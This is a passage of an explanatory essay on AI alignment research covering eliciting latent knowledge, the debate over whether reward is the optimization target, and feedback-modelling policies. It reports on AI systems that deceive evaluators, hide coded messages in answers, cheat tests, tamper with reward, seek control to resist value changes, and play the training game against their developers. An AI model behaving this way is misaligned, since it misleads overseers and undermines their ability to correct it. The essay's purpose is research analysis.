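A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain an entire model of human beliefs, including how they bear on one another, while the translator needs only a dictionary of how each human concept appears in the predictor. The builder could widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, since the translator would then need only a few dictionary entries while the simulator would still need most of the human model.

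The breaker responds by making the dictionary longer. Suppose a human model takes 10 million bits to write down and covers 1,000 concepts. If each concept takes 1,000 bits to translate, the dictionary needs 1 million bits and the penalty favours the translator. If the predictor's terms differ so much from ours that each concept takes 100,000 bits, the dictionary needs 100 million bits and the penalty favours the simulator. The simulator stays the same size because it takes only the film and the actions from the predictor. These figures are invented, but the breaker may choose them because nothing obvious limits how complicated the dictionary could be.

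#### Computation time

To answer even one question, the simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the whole film, whereas the translator can look up the answer in what the predictor has already computed. So the builder might penalize slow reporters.

Looking things up is also slow when the predictor is very large. If it has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on many of them, just reading them takes a lot of computation. But the builder has a better reply to this problem than to the one about complexity. The simulator has to do the best inference it can within the human picture of the world, and if that inference is hard, the translator saves a lot of time by reusing the predictor's results. This advantage might grow as AI systems get larger.

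The breaker therefore also has to assume that the questions in the training set don't require much reasoning. Reading an encrypted message without the key is extremely hard, but neither reporter could do it, so it wouldn't distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample offers much more hope than the earlier ones. They couldn't rule out a clever set of questions on which the translator would be reliably faster, and they left that for further research.

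#### Dependence on downstream variables

The predictor computes what is happening before it computes what the camera will show, so the film is "downstream" of the theft. The builder could therefore penalize a reporter for how much computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer. This would favor a translator, which can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, over a simulator, which must wait for the film. A further penalty on the reporter's own computation would prevent it from reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

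Suppose a thief steals the diamond and hides the empty pedestal behind a screen with a picture of the diamond on it. Long after the thief has gone, the screen tears. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has worked out that the theft will happen, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will tear, because the viewer's belief depends on that.

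The breaker's counterexample reverses the order. A very competent thief first rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will keep believing the diamond is safe, even though it hasn't yet computed whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so will finish before the honest reporter. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training set, the penalty favors it.

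#### Consistency

The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across cases. If two episodes have nearly identical actions and films, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case looks like a human simulator. The basic simulator handles each case separately, without checking that its answers are consistent, so a penalty for suspicious patterns would force it to do more computation. If it had to account for enough possible comparisons, answering truthfully might become the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

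The breaker's reporter chooses answers that look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth, and several different stories usually fit the same evidence. They also think the strategy might take little computation, because the checks depend on what people understand, not on the predictor's size. They call this argument very far from watertight, and think there may be a consistency check that gives the honest reporter a large advantage.

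#### Dependence on one predictor

A reporter that translates what one predictor knows would work only with that predictor, as a dictionary works for one language, while a human simulator would work with any predictor that represents films in the same way. That suggests penalizing a reporter for the number of predictors it works with. But a bad reporter could carry a description of the predictor it expects and give nonsense answers if the actual predictor doesn't match, so that it too works with exactly one. The description can be short even if the predictor is huge, as with a simulation in which an enormous number of atoms all obey the same few laws.

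The complexity penalty works only if the predictor's terms are close to ours, and the time penalty only if the questions are hard to reason about. Christiano and colleagues say that no penalty works in the worst case, but that the penalties make the bad reporter's job harder and narrow the set of situations in which training would prefer it. To estimate how likely the human simulator is, one could check whether the conditions in each counterexample hold in a real model.

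### The prize

In early 2022, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered the public $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample found so far. It listed nine features of a world, and a proposal had to handle all of them at once unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or contradicted one another. In that world, the predictor's model is arbitrarily large but has a shorter description than the human's. The human simulator reasons easily, and the predictor can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. After some thefts, nothing anyone does will ever reveal that something is wrong.

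ARC also warned entrants in the rules about a general strategy for the breaker, "get what you train for". Whatever loss the builder chooses, the breaker can suppose that the model produces outputs that minimize exactly that loss. ARC suspected that better data would never be enough, and that the loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

ARC received 197 proposals. It reports awarding 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Prizes went to proposals that had forced the breaker to add a new assumption, but ARC also published counterexamples to the prize-winning families of proposals. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

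One group of entrants started from the two worlds that look identical on film although the diamond is safe in only one, and proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the film, then picks one at random, using the predictor's internal state as the random seed. If a person would put the chance of a hidden theft at 10%, the reporter describes a theft in about a tenth of such cases. Its answers depend on the predictor's state but reveal nothing about whether a theft took place. This need not lower its reward in training, because people label only the cases they are sure about, and in those cases nearly all the situations it can choose from have the same answer.

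Other entrants required the answers to be useful as well as varied. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and training would reward the reporter when the answers helped. A dishonest reporter could pass by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals that this would break. It awarded prizes to proposals that restricted the wording and checked the answers for consistency. To defeat those, the breaker had to assume that a reporter could efficiently hide the code in its answers about things people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption.

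A third idea was to start with a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest policy, then strengthen the predictor in small steps and update the reporter each time. ARC notes that this is close to a common view among optimists in machine learning, who think that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates. The breaker supposes that the predictor at some point starts using a second, completely different way of representing the world. Even if the predictor relies on the new representation very little at first, the honest reporter needs an entirely new translation for it, while adding a human simulator could take a much smaller update. The result might be a reporter that is honest about some of what the predictor represents and simulates people for the rest.

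Several other families of proposals failed for reasons of their own:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize reporters whose workings help to predict people | The human simulator contains a model of a person | A scrambled simulator can give the same answers while its workings are useless for anything else |
| Penalize answers that jump when the predictor's state changes slightly | If thieves raise a fake screen faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the screen is too fast for the camera | The predictor might store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
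| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression might discard what the reporter needs to guess the viewer's beliefs | The most compact summary may itself record what a person would believe |
| Train in simulated worlds | Engineers know the right answers there | Realistic simulations are very hard to build, and honesty in a simulation may not carry over |

The prize didn't produce a worst-case solution, but many people independently arrived at similar ideas. The counterexamples to the better ideas needed stronger assumptions than the original human simulator did.

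### The authors' odds, and ARC's later work

Christiano and colleagues differed about their prospects. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture. They first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss that prefers the direct translator. By the end, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of achieving the wider goal, an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of severe failure. He said his optimism came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". All these figures concern whether a method exists that would rule out a human simulator, not how often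 ordinary training produces one.

ARC went on to study ways of explaining what a neural network computes. It released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, which is roughly the habit of treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. How to formalize this habit was an open problem, which ARC called central to its approach to ELK at the time. ARC later described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's parts produce its behaviour, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification.

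More recent work is about estimating how often a network misbehaves. The usual method is to run the network on a sample of inputs and count the failures. But if it misbehaves on one input in a billion, a sample of a million has only about a 0.1% chance of including any failures. Mechanistic estimation instead calculates the rate from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on certain mathematical problems, and one of its researchers wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first joining as an intern in 2022.

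By mid-2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* had described a pipeline for aligning a powerful AI, though the post gives one researcher's view and doesn't speak for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC would detect structure as it forms during a model's training, use that structure to improve a mechanistic estimator, and then use the estimator to assess the model's safety. The post adds that earlier public overviews leave out much of what ARC now considers central. In *Returning to ARC*, the returning executive director says ARC aims to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect and address misalignment, and calls this an ambitious bet.

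That aim is broader than ELK and doesn't mention a reporter, but there is some continuity. The 2021 report had suggested that one might tell the two reporters apart by the reasons their answers are consistent, and an explanation of a network's behaviour could supply those reasons. ARC seems to have kept the same ambition but moved from studying a reporter's training to studying the computation inside a model.

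### A formal version of the argument

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized part of the argument using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In their main example, an AI reads a weather report with temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers can't observe it directly, so the reward they give can't depend directly on it.

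They separate truth from honesty. If the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations)

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is false. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments this gap closes for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to identify the right answer. Its best guesses are then always correct, so being honest and being truthful come to the same thing. Developers who could always recognize the truth could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers.

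Real evaluators can only reward what they believe to be true. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator, which is the human simulator with any kind of evaluator in place of the human. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change of conditions being considered. Two of their theorems then cover the cases with and without labelling errors:

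- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator.

The theorem about mistakes agrees with the Bayesian calculation, in which predictable errors favoured the simulator. It is a strong result about agents that collect all the available reward, but it doesn't predict the behaviour of a trained network that ignores a few odd labels. The proof also assumes that an answer affects nothing else that determines the reward. This assumption would fail if the reporter's answers helped to choose the SmartVault's plans and the reward depended on how those plans turned out.

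The theorem about perfect labels is closer to the argument from existence and has the same weak point. It applies to a strategy that is indifferent between all robustly capable agents, which takes literally the premise that nothing favours the intended policy. Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly in their abstract, writing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest one. But the theorem doesn't exclude the possibility that the inductive bias of gradient descent always leads to the honest agent, and "may produce" gives no probability. The theorem does show that perfect labels alone can't guarantee honesty, so a guarantee has to come from something that favours honest agents over the other robustly capable ones.

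Friedl and colleagues treat ELK as an open problem and offer no solution. They also assume that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. The evaluation simulator still fits the feedback under this assumption, so it can exist without an alien predictor. But with shared variables, the direct translator would have little to translate, and a simple penalty on complexity would probably favour it. In ARC's game, the breaker needs ontology mismatch mainly to defeat that kind of remedy.

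## The claim that reward is not what learned policies aim at

In ARC's game, the breaker may assume any plausible policy and doesn't have to explain how training would produce it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner instead examines how each reward changes a network during training, and concludes that training is unlikely to produce a policy that cares mainly about reward. He was arguing against a stronger claim than ARC's, that reinforcement learning will produce reward maximizers because its purpose is to maximize reward.

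### What Turner claims

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses things like "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward". A reward optimizer would give up a pizza for the reward that normally comes with eating it. The definition concerns only behavior, so an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward anywhere in its network or searching for ways to get it. High reward alone doesn't make an agent a reward optimizer. A robot that gets a point for each piece of trash it puts away will score well whether it cares about points or about trash, and someone would have to make it choose between the two to find out which.

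Turner makes three claims:

1. **Reward is not the target by definition.** An algorithm that adjusts a policy in response to reward doesn't thereby settle what the policy aims at.
2. **Reward functions do not represent goals.** A utility function says how good each outcome is. A reward is a number that tells the algorithm how to change the network, so designers should treat it as a way of building habits and skills.
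3. **Trained systems will not primarily optimize the reward signal.** They may care about reward a little, but other things will matter more to them.

The claim about definitions is the easiest to accept. Several researchers replied that they had accepted it for years, and one suggested that people should distinguish the target of the training algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. Turner doubted that researchers had fully understood the point. According to Turner, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio said in a talk that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers by default and was incredulous when Turner disagreed, though Bengio later seemed to soften the claim.

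The claim about trained systems is a forecast, and it could be wrong even if the other two are right. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later worried that readers would take him to mean that reward-seeking was unlikely. He thinks various forms of it are very likely, and that this is compatible with Turner's main point. In the discussion under the essay, Turner gave a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding primarily on the basis of something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

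### How reward changes a policy

In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. "Model-free" means that the algorithm adjusts the policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, the policy π gives each available action a probability, which depends on the network's adjustable numbers θ. The agent is in situation s, takes action a and receives reward R. The algorithm then changes θ by

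Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction to move θ that makes action a more likely in situation s, and α is a fixed step size. The reward only scales the step. A reward of 2 moves the network twice as far as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 doesn't move it at all, and a negative reward makes the action less likely. Engineers usually subtract a baseline from R, such as the average reward, so that an action becomes more likely only if its reward is above the baseline.

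Suppose a robot either puts a can in the trash or wanders off, and one adjustable number, the log-odds of using the trash can, controls the choice. At first it uses the trash can 20% of the time, a log-odds of about −1.39. With α = 0.5, a reward of 1 for using the trash can raises the log-odds to −0.99 and the probability to 27%. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 36%.

The formula contains only the action the robot took. If the robot wandered off, the algorithm gets no information about the reward it would have earned by using the trash can. The reward also goes to the algorithm, not to the network, so the network can improve for a long time without representing reward. The updates strengthen whatever leads the robot to act well, such as recognizing trash and moving its arm. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people imagine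 something the agent enjoys and wants more of.

He does describe a way for an agent to become a reward optimizer. Suppose you go out for pizza partly because you think "this will be so rewarding". When you eat and get reward, your brain strengthens the thoughts that led you there, including the one about reward. Over many meals, you might come to act for the sake of reward. But this only works if thoughts about reward already guide what you do. If you went because the shop was nearby and you like your friends, your brain strengthens those thoughts instead.

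One objection is that an early robot could think "if putting trash away leads to reward, then move the arm", and that training would then strengthen this thought. Turner replies that a robot in a blue room could equally think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, then move the arm", but nobody expects training to make it obsessed with blue walls. He asks why anyone would single out the thought about reward.

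### Rewards that the policy never finds

Some algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow from each state, and repeatedly passes high values back to neighbouring states. If taking a drug on the other side of the world would bring enormous reward, the high value spreads back through the table until the agent sets off to get it. Turner points out that this would let a learning algorithm force you to become an addict. The proofs assume that the algorithm covers every possibility, but a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

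A policy-gradient method can strengthen only the actions that the policy tries. If the policy takes an option with probability p in each episode, the chance that it tries the option at least once in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 10,000 episodes, this gives:

| Chance of trying the option in one episode | Expected number of tries | Chance of at least one try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
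| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If the robot would seize the reward button only once in a million episodes, 99 out of 100 such training runs will never reward it for doing so. The amount of reward the button would have given makes no difference to those runs. Turner gives a more extreme example, in which a glitch in the game StarCraft gives a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions. Even if a player chose each correct action with 90% probability, it would complete the sequence only about twice in 100 trillion attempts.

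One try may not be enough either. With the robot's step size, a single reward of 1 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million option to only about 1.6 in a million, while a reward of 30 would raise it to 77%. PPO, a widely used successor to REINFORCE, limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy, which makes such jumps less likely. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first.

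A low starting probability protects against reward-seeking only when training is short. Over 10 million episodes, a policy will almost certainly try an option that it has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing in each episode.

Turner also argues that a capable agent may avoid the button on purpose. Suppose the robot has come to care about putting trash away, and then learns that pressing the button causes the updates. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, and eventually it would spend its time pressing the button instead of putting trash away. So the robot decides against it, much as someone might refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted. Turner would still keep the button away from the robot until it can foresee this. His collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its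 values. The robot would then be seeking power rather than reward, which is still worrying.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano disagreed in the comments under the essay. He accepted that learned policies probably don't purely optimize anything and that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy. But he wrote that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. So he usually expects gradient descent to select the reward-directed policy over time.

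The reward-directed policy does better because reward is never a perfect measure of the task. Another commenter gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which response will get the highest rating. Ordinary training has many cases where the highest-rated response isn't quite the best one, so the AI can do this without first stumbling on a hidden button. Christiano therefore thinks the difficulty of exploration is mostly irrelevant.

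The policy-gradient formula shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose a model has two habits. It either tries to do the task, which earns an average reward of 0.90, or tries to please the grader, which earns 0.92. If p is the probability that it tries to please the grader, then the log-odds of doing so rise in an average episode by

α · p · (1 − p) · (0.92 − 0.90)

With α = 0.5, a model that starts by trying to please the grader 1% of the time will do so half the time after about 11,000 episodes. Starting at one in a thousand, it will need about 100,000 episodes, and at one in a million, about 100 million. This calculation leaves out random variation and the way habits in a real network overlap. Still, it partly supports both Christiano's view that a small, steady advantage eventually wins and Turner's view that this may happen long after training stops.

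Christiano also asked how Turner's account could explain GPT-3, an early large language model. He argued that if training only strengthens thoughts that the network already has, a model that starts out with statistical associations between words should never begin to consider what the words mean. Turner replied that he had never thought training only reshuffles existing thoughts, since networks start as random noise and still learn. He later conceded that his emphasis on strengthening earlier computations had been imprecise or wrong, and edited the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This concession matters because the new wording allows for training to build a concern for reward that wasn't there before.

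However, Turner did not accept that a policy's lower loss explains why training would find it. He wrote that a lower loss may explain why an event should happen, but he wanted the chain of causes that makes it happen. For example, an agent that gets reward for leaving a maze has to tell exits from walls to turn right at the exit but not at a wall, so the updates will build a representation of the maze. Nothing similar would lead them to build a representation of the place in computer memory that stores the reward. He added that selecting for something doesn't generally produce agents that pursue it, since evolution selected for reproductive success but humans mostly pursue other things.

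Christiano thought the human evidence was weak because human brains seem to contain much more than a search for high reward. He agreed that his own argument wasn't a theorem, but thought that if one policy had a lower loss than another, that was a strong initial reason to expect it. In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra similarly says that expecting otherwise amounts to claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent consistently falls short.

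The maze example seems right about the stored number. It is a weaker argument against a policy that models the person giving the ratings, because that person's opinions are part of the world the policy has to deal with. A model that writes essays for human raters would benefit from learning what raters like, even if it never learns where their scores are stored.

### Systems that plan

Turner's mechanism applies least well to systems that search for high reward while running. An extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doesn't think we can learn much about real systems from it, because he knows of no training process that approaches it.

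A more ordinary case is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes, say, 16 answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Even if the language model doesn't aim at reward, the system as a whole optimizes for the reward model's score each time someone uses it.

AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, is harder to classify. It searches through sequences of moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The pseudonymous writer gwern cited AlphaZero as an exception to Turner's thesis. Turner disagreed, because the search relies on a network that past rewards have shaped. He would accept that reward was the target if AlphaZero chose its moves mainly by searching over the reward signal itself, but he thinks it doesn't.

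Gwern answered that, with enough time, the search would correct every mistake in the network's estimates and find the true result of each line of play. He also pointed out that such programs gave up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory more certain, because their reward counted only wins, not the margin. These examples show that such a program can abandon a rough proxy, like capturing pieces. But in Go the task and the reward are the same thing, so the examples don't show that the program would prefer a recorded win to a real one, which is what Turner's definition is about.

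Gwern also argued that a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that pursues reward. Suppose a machine has two arms, and at first only the left one gives reward. A simple network that receives no input will learn to choose left, and will go on choosing left forever if the reward moves to the right arm after training stops. Now suppose you train a network with memory, give it a record of its past rewards, and move the reward between the arms from time to time. If the reward moves again after training stops, this network will fail perhaps five times and then change arms. It has learned to find out which arm gives reward, although the algorithm that trained it used reward only to scale updates.

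This example shows that Turner can't infer what a policy does from the formula used to train it. But as with Go, getting the reward is the only task here, so the example doesn't show whether the network would choose reward over some other task.

Planning is also a problem for the claim that agents will protect their values. In the comments, Turner described an agent that came to like raspberries through training and could walk through a maze to a blueberry worth 100 times as much reward. He argued that it might avoid the maze because it can foresee that the reward would make it want blueberries instead. A critic replied that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward. The critic expected EfficientZero, an existing algorithm that plans with a learned model, to go straight to the blueberry.

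Steven Byrnes, who studies how learning works in the brain, took a position between them. If reward and task completion go together early in training, an agent might come to want either or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent that mostly wanted to complete the task might then avoid situations where reward and task completion no longer go together. Byrnes would add "necessarily" to Turner's claim, so that it said only that an agent need not end up trying to maximize reward. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it gives less assurance that an agent won't try to.

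### Reward hacking and the later essay

By 2025, coding models were often cheating on their tests, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He answered on 19 December 2025 in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He blames the confusion on the term "reward hacking", which a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues defined broadly enough to cover two different behaviours.

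In reward optimization, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. It might rewrite its reward function to return the largest possible number, or search for the input that gets the highest score from its reward model. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as storing the expected answers to unit tests. Turner says that people have observed "basically pure specification gaming", and that his 2022 essay was never about that.

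The boundary between changing the reward function and changing its inputs isn't always clear. One commenter mentioned an AI that had to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer to return zero, which looks a lot like tampering with the reward. Byrnes suggested asking where in the causal chain the AI intervenes. The timer supplies information to the reward function, like a camera, so he would say that the AI changed an input and left the reward function alone. He accepted that there are probably borderline cases.

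| What the AI does | What it interferes with | Turner's category |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the expected test answers in its program | Nothing, it only submits bad work | Specification gaming |
| Changes a timer to return zero | An input to the reward function | Disputed |
| Searches for whatever its reward model scores highest | Nothing, but the score is its aim | Reward optimization |
| Rewrites the reward function | The reward function | Reward optimization |

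Other commenters doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. One thought that OpenAI's model o3 really "wants" to solve the task, where "solving" it can include tampering with test code, but would not short-circuit its own reward even if it could. He expected that stronger versions of this tendency could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as true reward optimization. Another asked how his plans should differ, given that most deployed systems have no reward signal to overwrite. Someone replied that protecting the reward function becomes much more important if you expect a true reward optimizer, and that future systems may keep receiving rewards after deployment.

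Turner also warns against reading too much into a model's written reasoning. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" does not necessarily value reward for its own sake. It may just be using "higher reward" to mean doing well, repeating training text about how AIs think, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

This caution also applies to his own conclusion. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never tampered with its reward function, and says flatly that language models aren't trying to maximize their reward signals. But he also says that nobody has experimental data on reward optimization without tampering, or a reliable way to test why a model chose an action. This better supports the weaker claim that nobody has shown that models are trying to maximize reward. Højmark and colleagues have since come closer to providing the missing evidence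 by measuring how far models follow what they believe about a grader. Their measure doesn't separate valuing reward from seeking it for other reasons.

### What Turner changed his mind about

In the same essay, Turner withdrew an argument he had made in 2022. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if it did so early in training, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward that early, just as people grow to love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. He had been picturing a robot that starts out knowing nothing. But a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text when reinforcement learning begins, including text about rewards, AI training and AIs that seek reward. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present from the start, and training can strengthen them.

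Turner had said in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed pretrained language models, but the gap is important. In the example with the two habits, raising the starting probability of trying to please the grader from one in a million to one in a hundred cut the time that habit needed from about 100 million episodes to about 11,000. Pretraining might raise the probability by more or less, but it weakens Turner's argument about exploration as well as the one he withdrew. Pretraining also provides an answer to his question about the blue wall, since many texts describe AIs that want reward and few describe AIs that want blue walls.

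Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons:

- Models have read that smart AIs always try to get reward. If a model comes to regard itself as a smart AI, it may act accordingly.
- It has turned out to be easier than he expected to get models to do what people want. It would therefore probably be easy to make one prioritize reward, by telling it to or by training it to.
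- Models already have the concept of reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any tendency to seek it.

The variety of tasks in modern training may also favor policies that aim at reward. If a model does 1,000 episodes on each of 50 tasks, a habit that is useful for only one task can be reinforced in at most 1,000 episodes, while thinking about what will earn reward could be reinforced in all 50,000. Turner noted this in 2022, but added that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

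*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can start out less probable and still dominate after training, provided that training is diverse enough. The boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating is roughly a straight line when initial probability and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A commenter on the paper noted that this depends on whether what the model learns in one environment transfers to others, and that a model that thinks explicitly about reward may also find good strategies faster. The result is a hypothesis about real training, and the toy model doesn't show which side of the boundary a given company's model is on.

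### Two predictions

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer. To make this testable, he wrote down two questions and what would count as a yes. For the main question, someone would have to publish a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major lab or a credible replication about a system trained by reinforcement learning, and the system would have to meet all of these conditions:

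- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse kinds of task.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told the system to maximize reward or trained it on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

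The other question asks whether reinforcement learning alone is responsible, or whether the model is imitating the AIs it has read about. The answer is yes only if the main question gets a yes and at least one further condition holds:

- Someone replicates the result with a model whose pretraining included no text about AI.
- The behaviour persists after researchers remove the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AIs, using a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable.
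- A credible analysis shows that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from imitating a misaligned AI.

These criteria would make it hard for Turner to explain away a clear case, but they are narrower than his 2022 definition, which required no attempt to influence the signal. Suppose a model always wrote what its grader would approve, even when it knew the work was wrong, but never tampered with the scoring system. It could easily pass the 70% test. Whether it met the condition about influence would depend on whether "deceiving the process that assigns reward" includes handing in false work that the grader believes. The answer to Turner's questions could therefore be "no" even if models showed a good deal of behaviour that most people would call reward-seeking.

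### What this means for the human simulator

The reporter that worried ARC, the human simulator, raises the same difficulty. If thieves have secretly swapped the diamond, the simulator gives the answer the labellers would approve instead of the true one. Read literally, that is a choice of reward over task completion, but the simulator doesn't have to value reward to make it. Training could therefore produce a human simulator even if Turner's forecast about trained systems is entirely correct.

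Most of his arguments for the forecast don't apply to the simulator. A robot has to press the reward button before training can reinforce pressing it, but training can reinforce the simulator without any unusual behaviour, because it gives the same answers as the honest reporter on the training questions. In supervised learning, each label also specifies which answer to favour, whether or not the reporter would have given it. The argument that agents protect their values doesn't apply either, since a reporter doesn't need goals or foresight about its own training.

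The comparison with the blue wall is the strongest one, but the wall doesn't cause the robot's reward, whereas the labeller's beliefs do cause the labels. Repainting the room would leave the rewards unchanged, but fooling the labeller changes the labels, and training then favours a reporter that the same trick would have fooled. This is a reason to expect a reporter that follows the labeller's beliefs and not some accidental feature of the data.

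Turner's point about the maze leaves both reporters possible. An agent learns to represent exits and walls because it needs them to choose correctly, but a reporter could match the labels by representing either where the diamond is or what a viewer would think. Turner's later point about pretraining seems to make the simulator more likely, at least for a reporter built on a language model. Such a model has learned from human writing, so it probably knows a lot about what people believe before anyone trains it to answer questions. If training can strengthen thoughts about reward because the model already has them, it can strengthen thoughts about the questioner's beliefs for the same reason.

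It is still useful to follow Turner's general advice, which is to imagine policies that would score well in training, mostly to generate possible failures, and then ask whether training would plausibly produce them. ARC has taken the first step by describing the human simulator. Turner's account of reward doesn't show that training wouldn't produce this policy. If training did produce it, the usual precautions against reward optimizers wouldn't help, because they restrict access to the reward function and the stored scores, and the human simulator uses neither.

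## Likelihood: which of two equally scored policies training tends to find

Whether training tends to produce a human simulator, or any other feedback-modelling policy, depends partly on whether that policy scores the same as the intended one. Real evaluators make mistakes, and a policy that predicts those mistakes can score higher than the intended policy. If the scores are equal, the inductive bias of training determines which policy it tends to find. Researchers who expect feedback-modelling policies mostly argue that such policies score higher, while those who don't mostly argue that the intended policy is easier to learn.

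### Evaluators who make mistakes

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, made a detailed case for expecting a feedback-modelling policy. She imagines a company, Magma, that wants a model called Alex to do everything a human scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Finally, it is trained by reinforcement learning on varied tasks, such as solving maths puzzles, writing software and giving business advice. People decide the rewards, either by judging the work themselves or by trusting an automatic measure such as a game score.

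Cotra argues that if this makes Alex as capable as a scientist, Alex will also understand how Magma trains it and what its raters are like. She compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades. Such a model can score well by "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people at Magma and knowingly disregarding what they want whenever that earns more reward. This policy involves pursuing a goal, which the human simulator needn't do.

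The two policies earn different scores whenever a rater is wrong and Alex knows it. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have scored higher by hiding this. In a less blatant case, a model that manages a supply chain could make it more efficient day to day in ways that also make it more fragile in a rare shortage, and people would notice only the efficiency.

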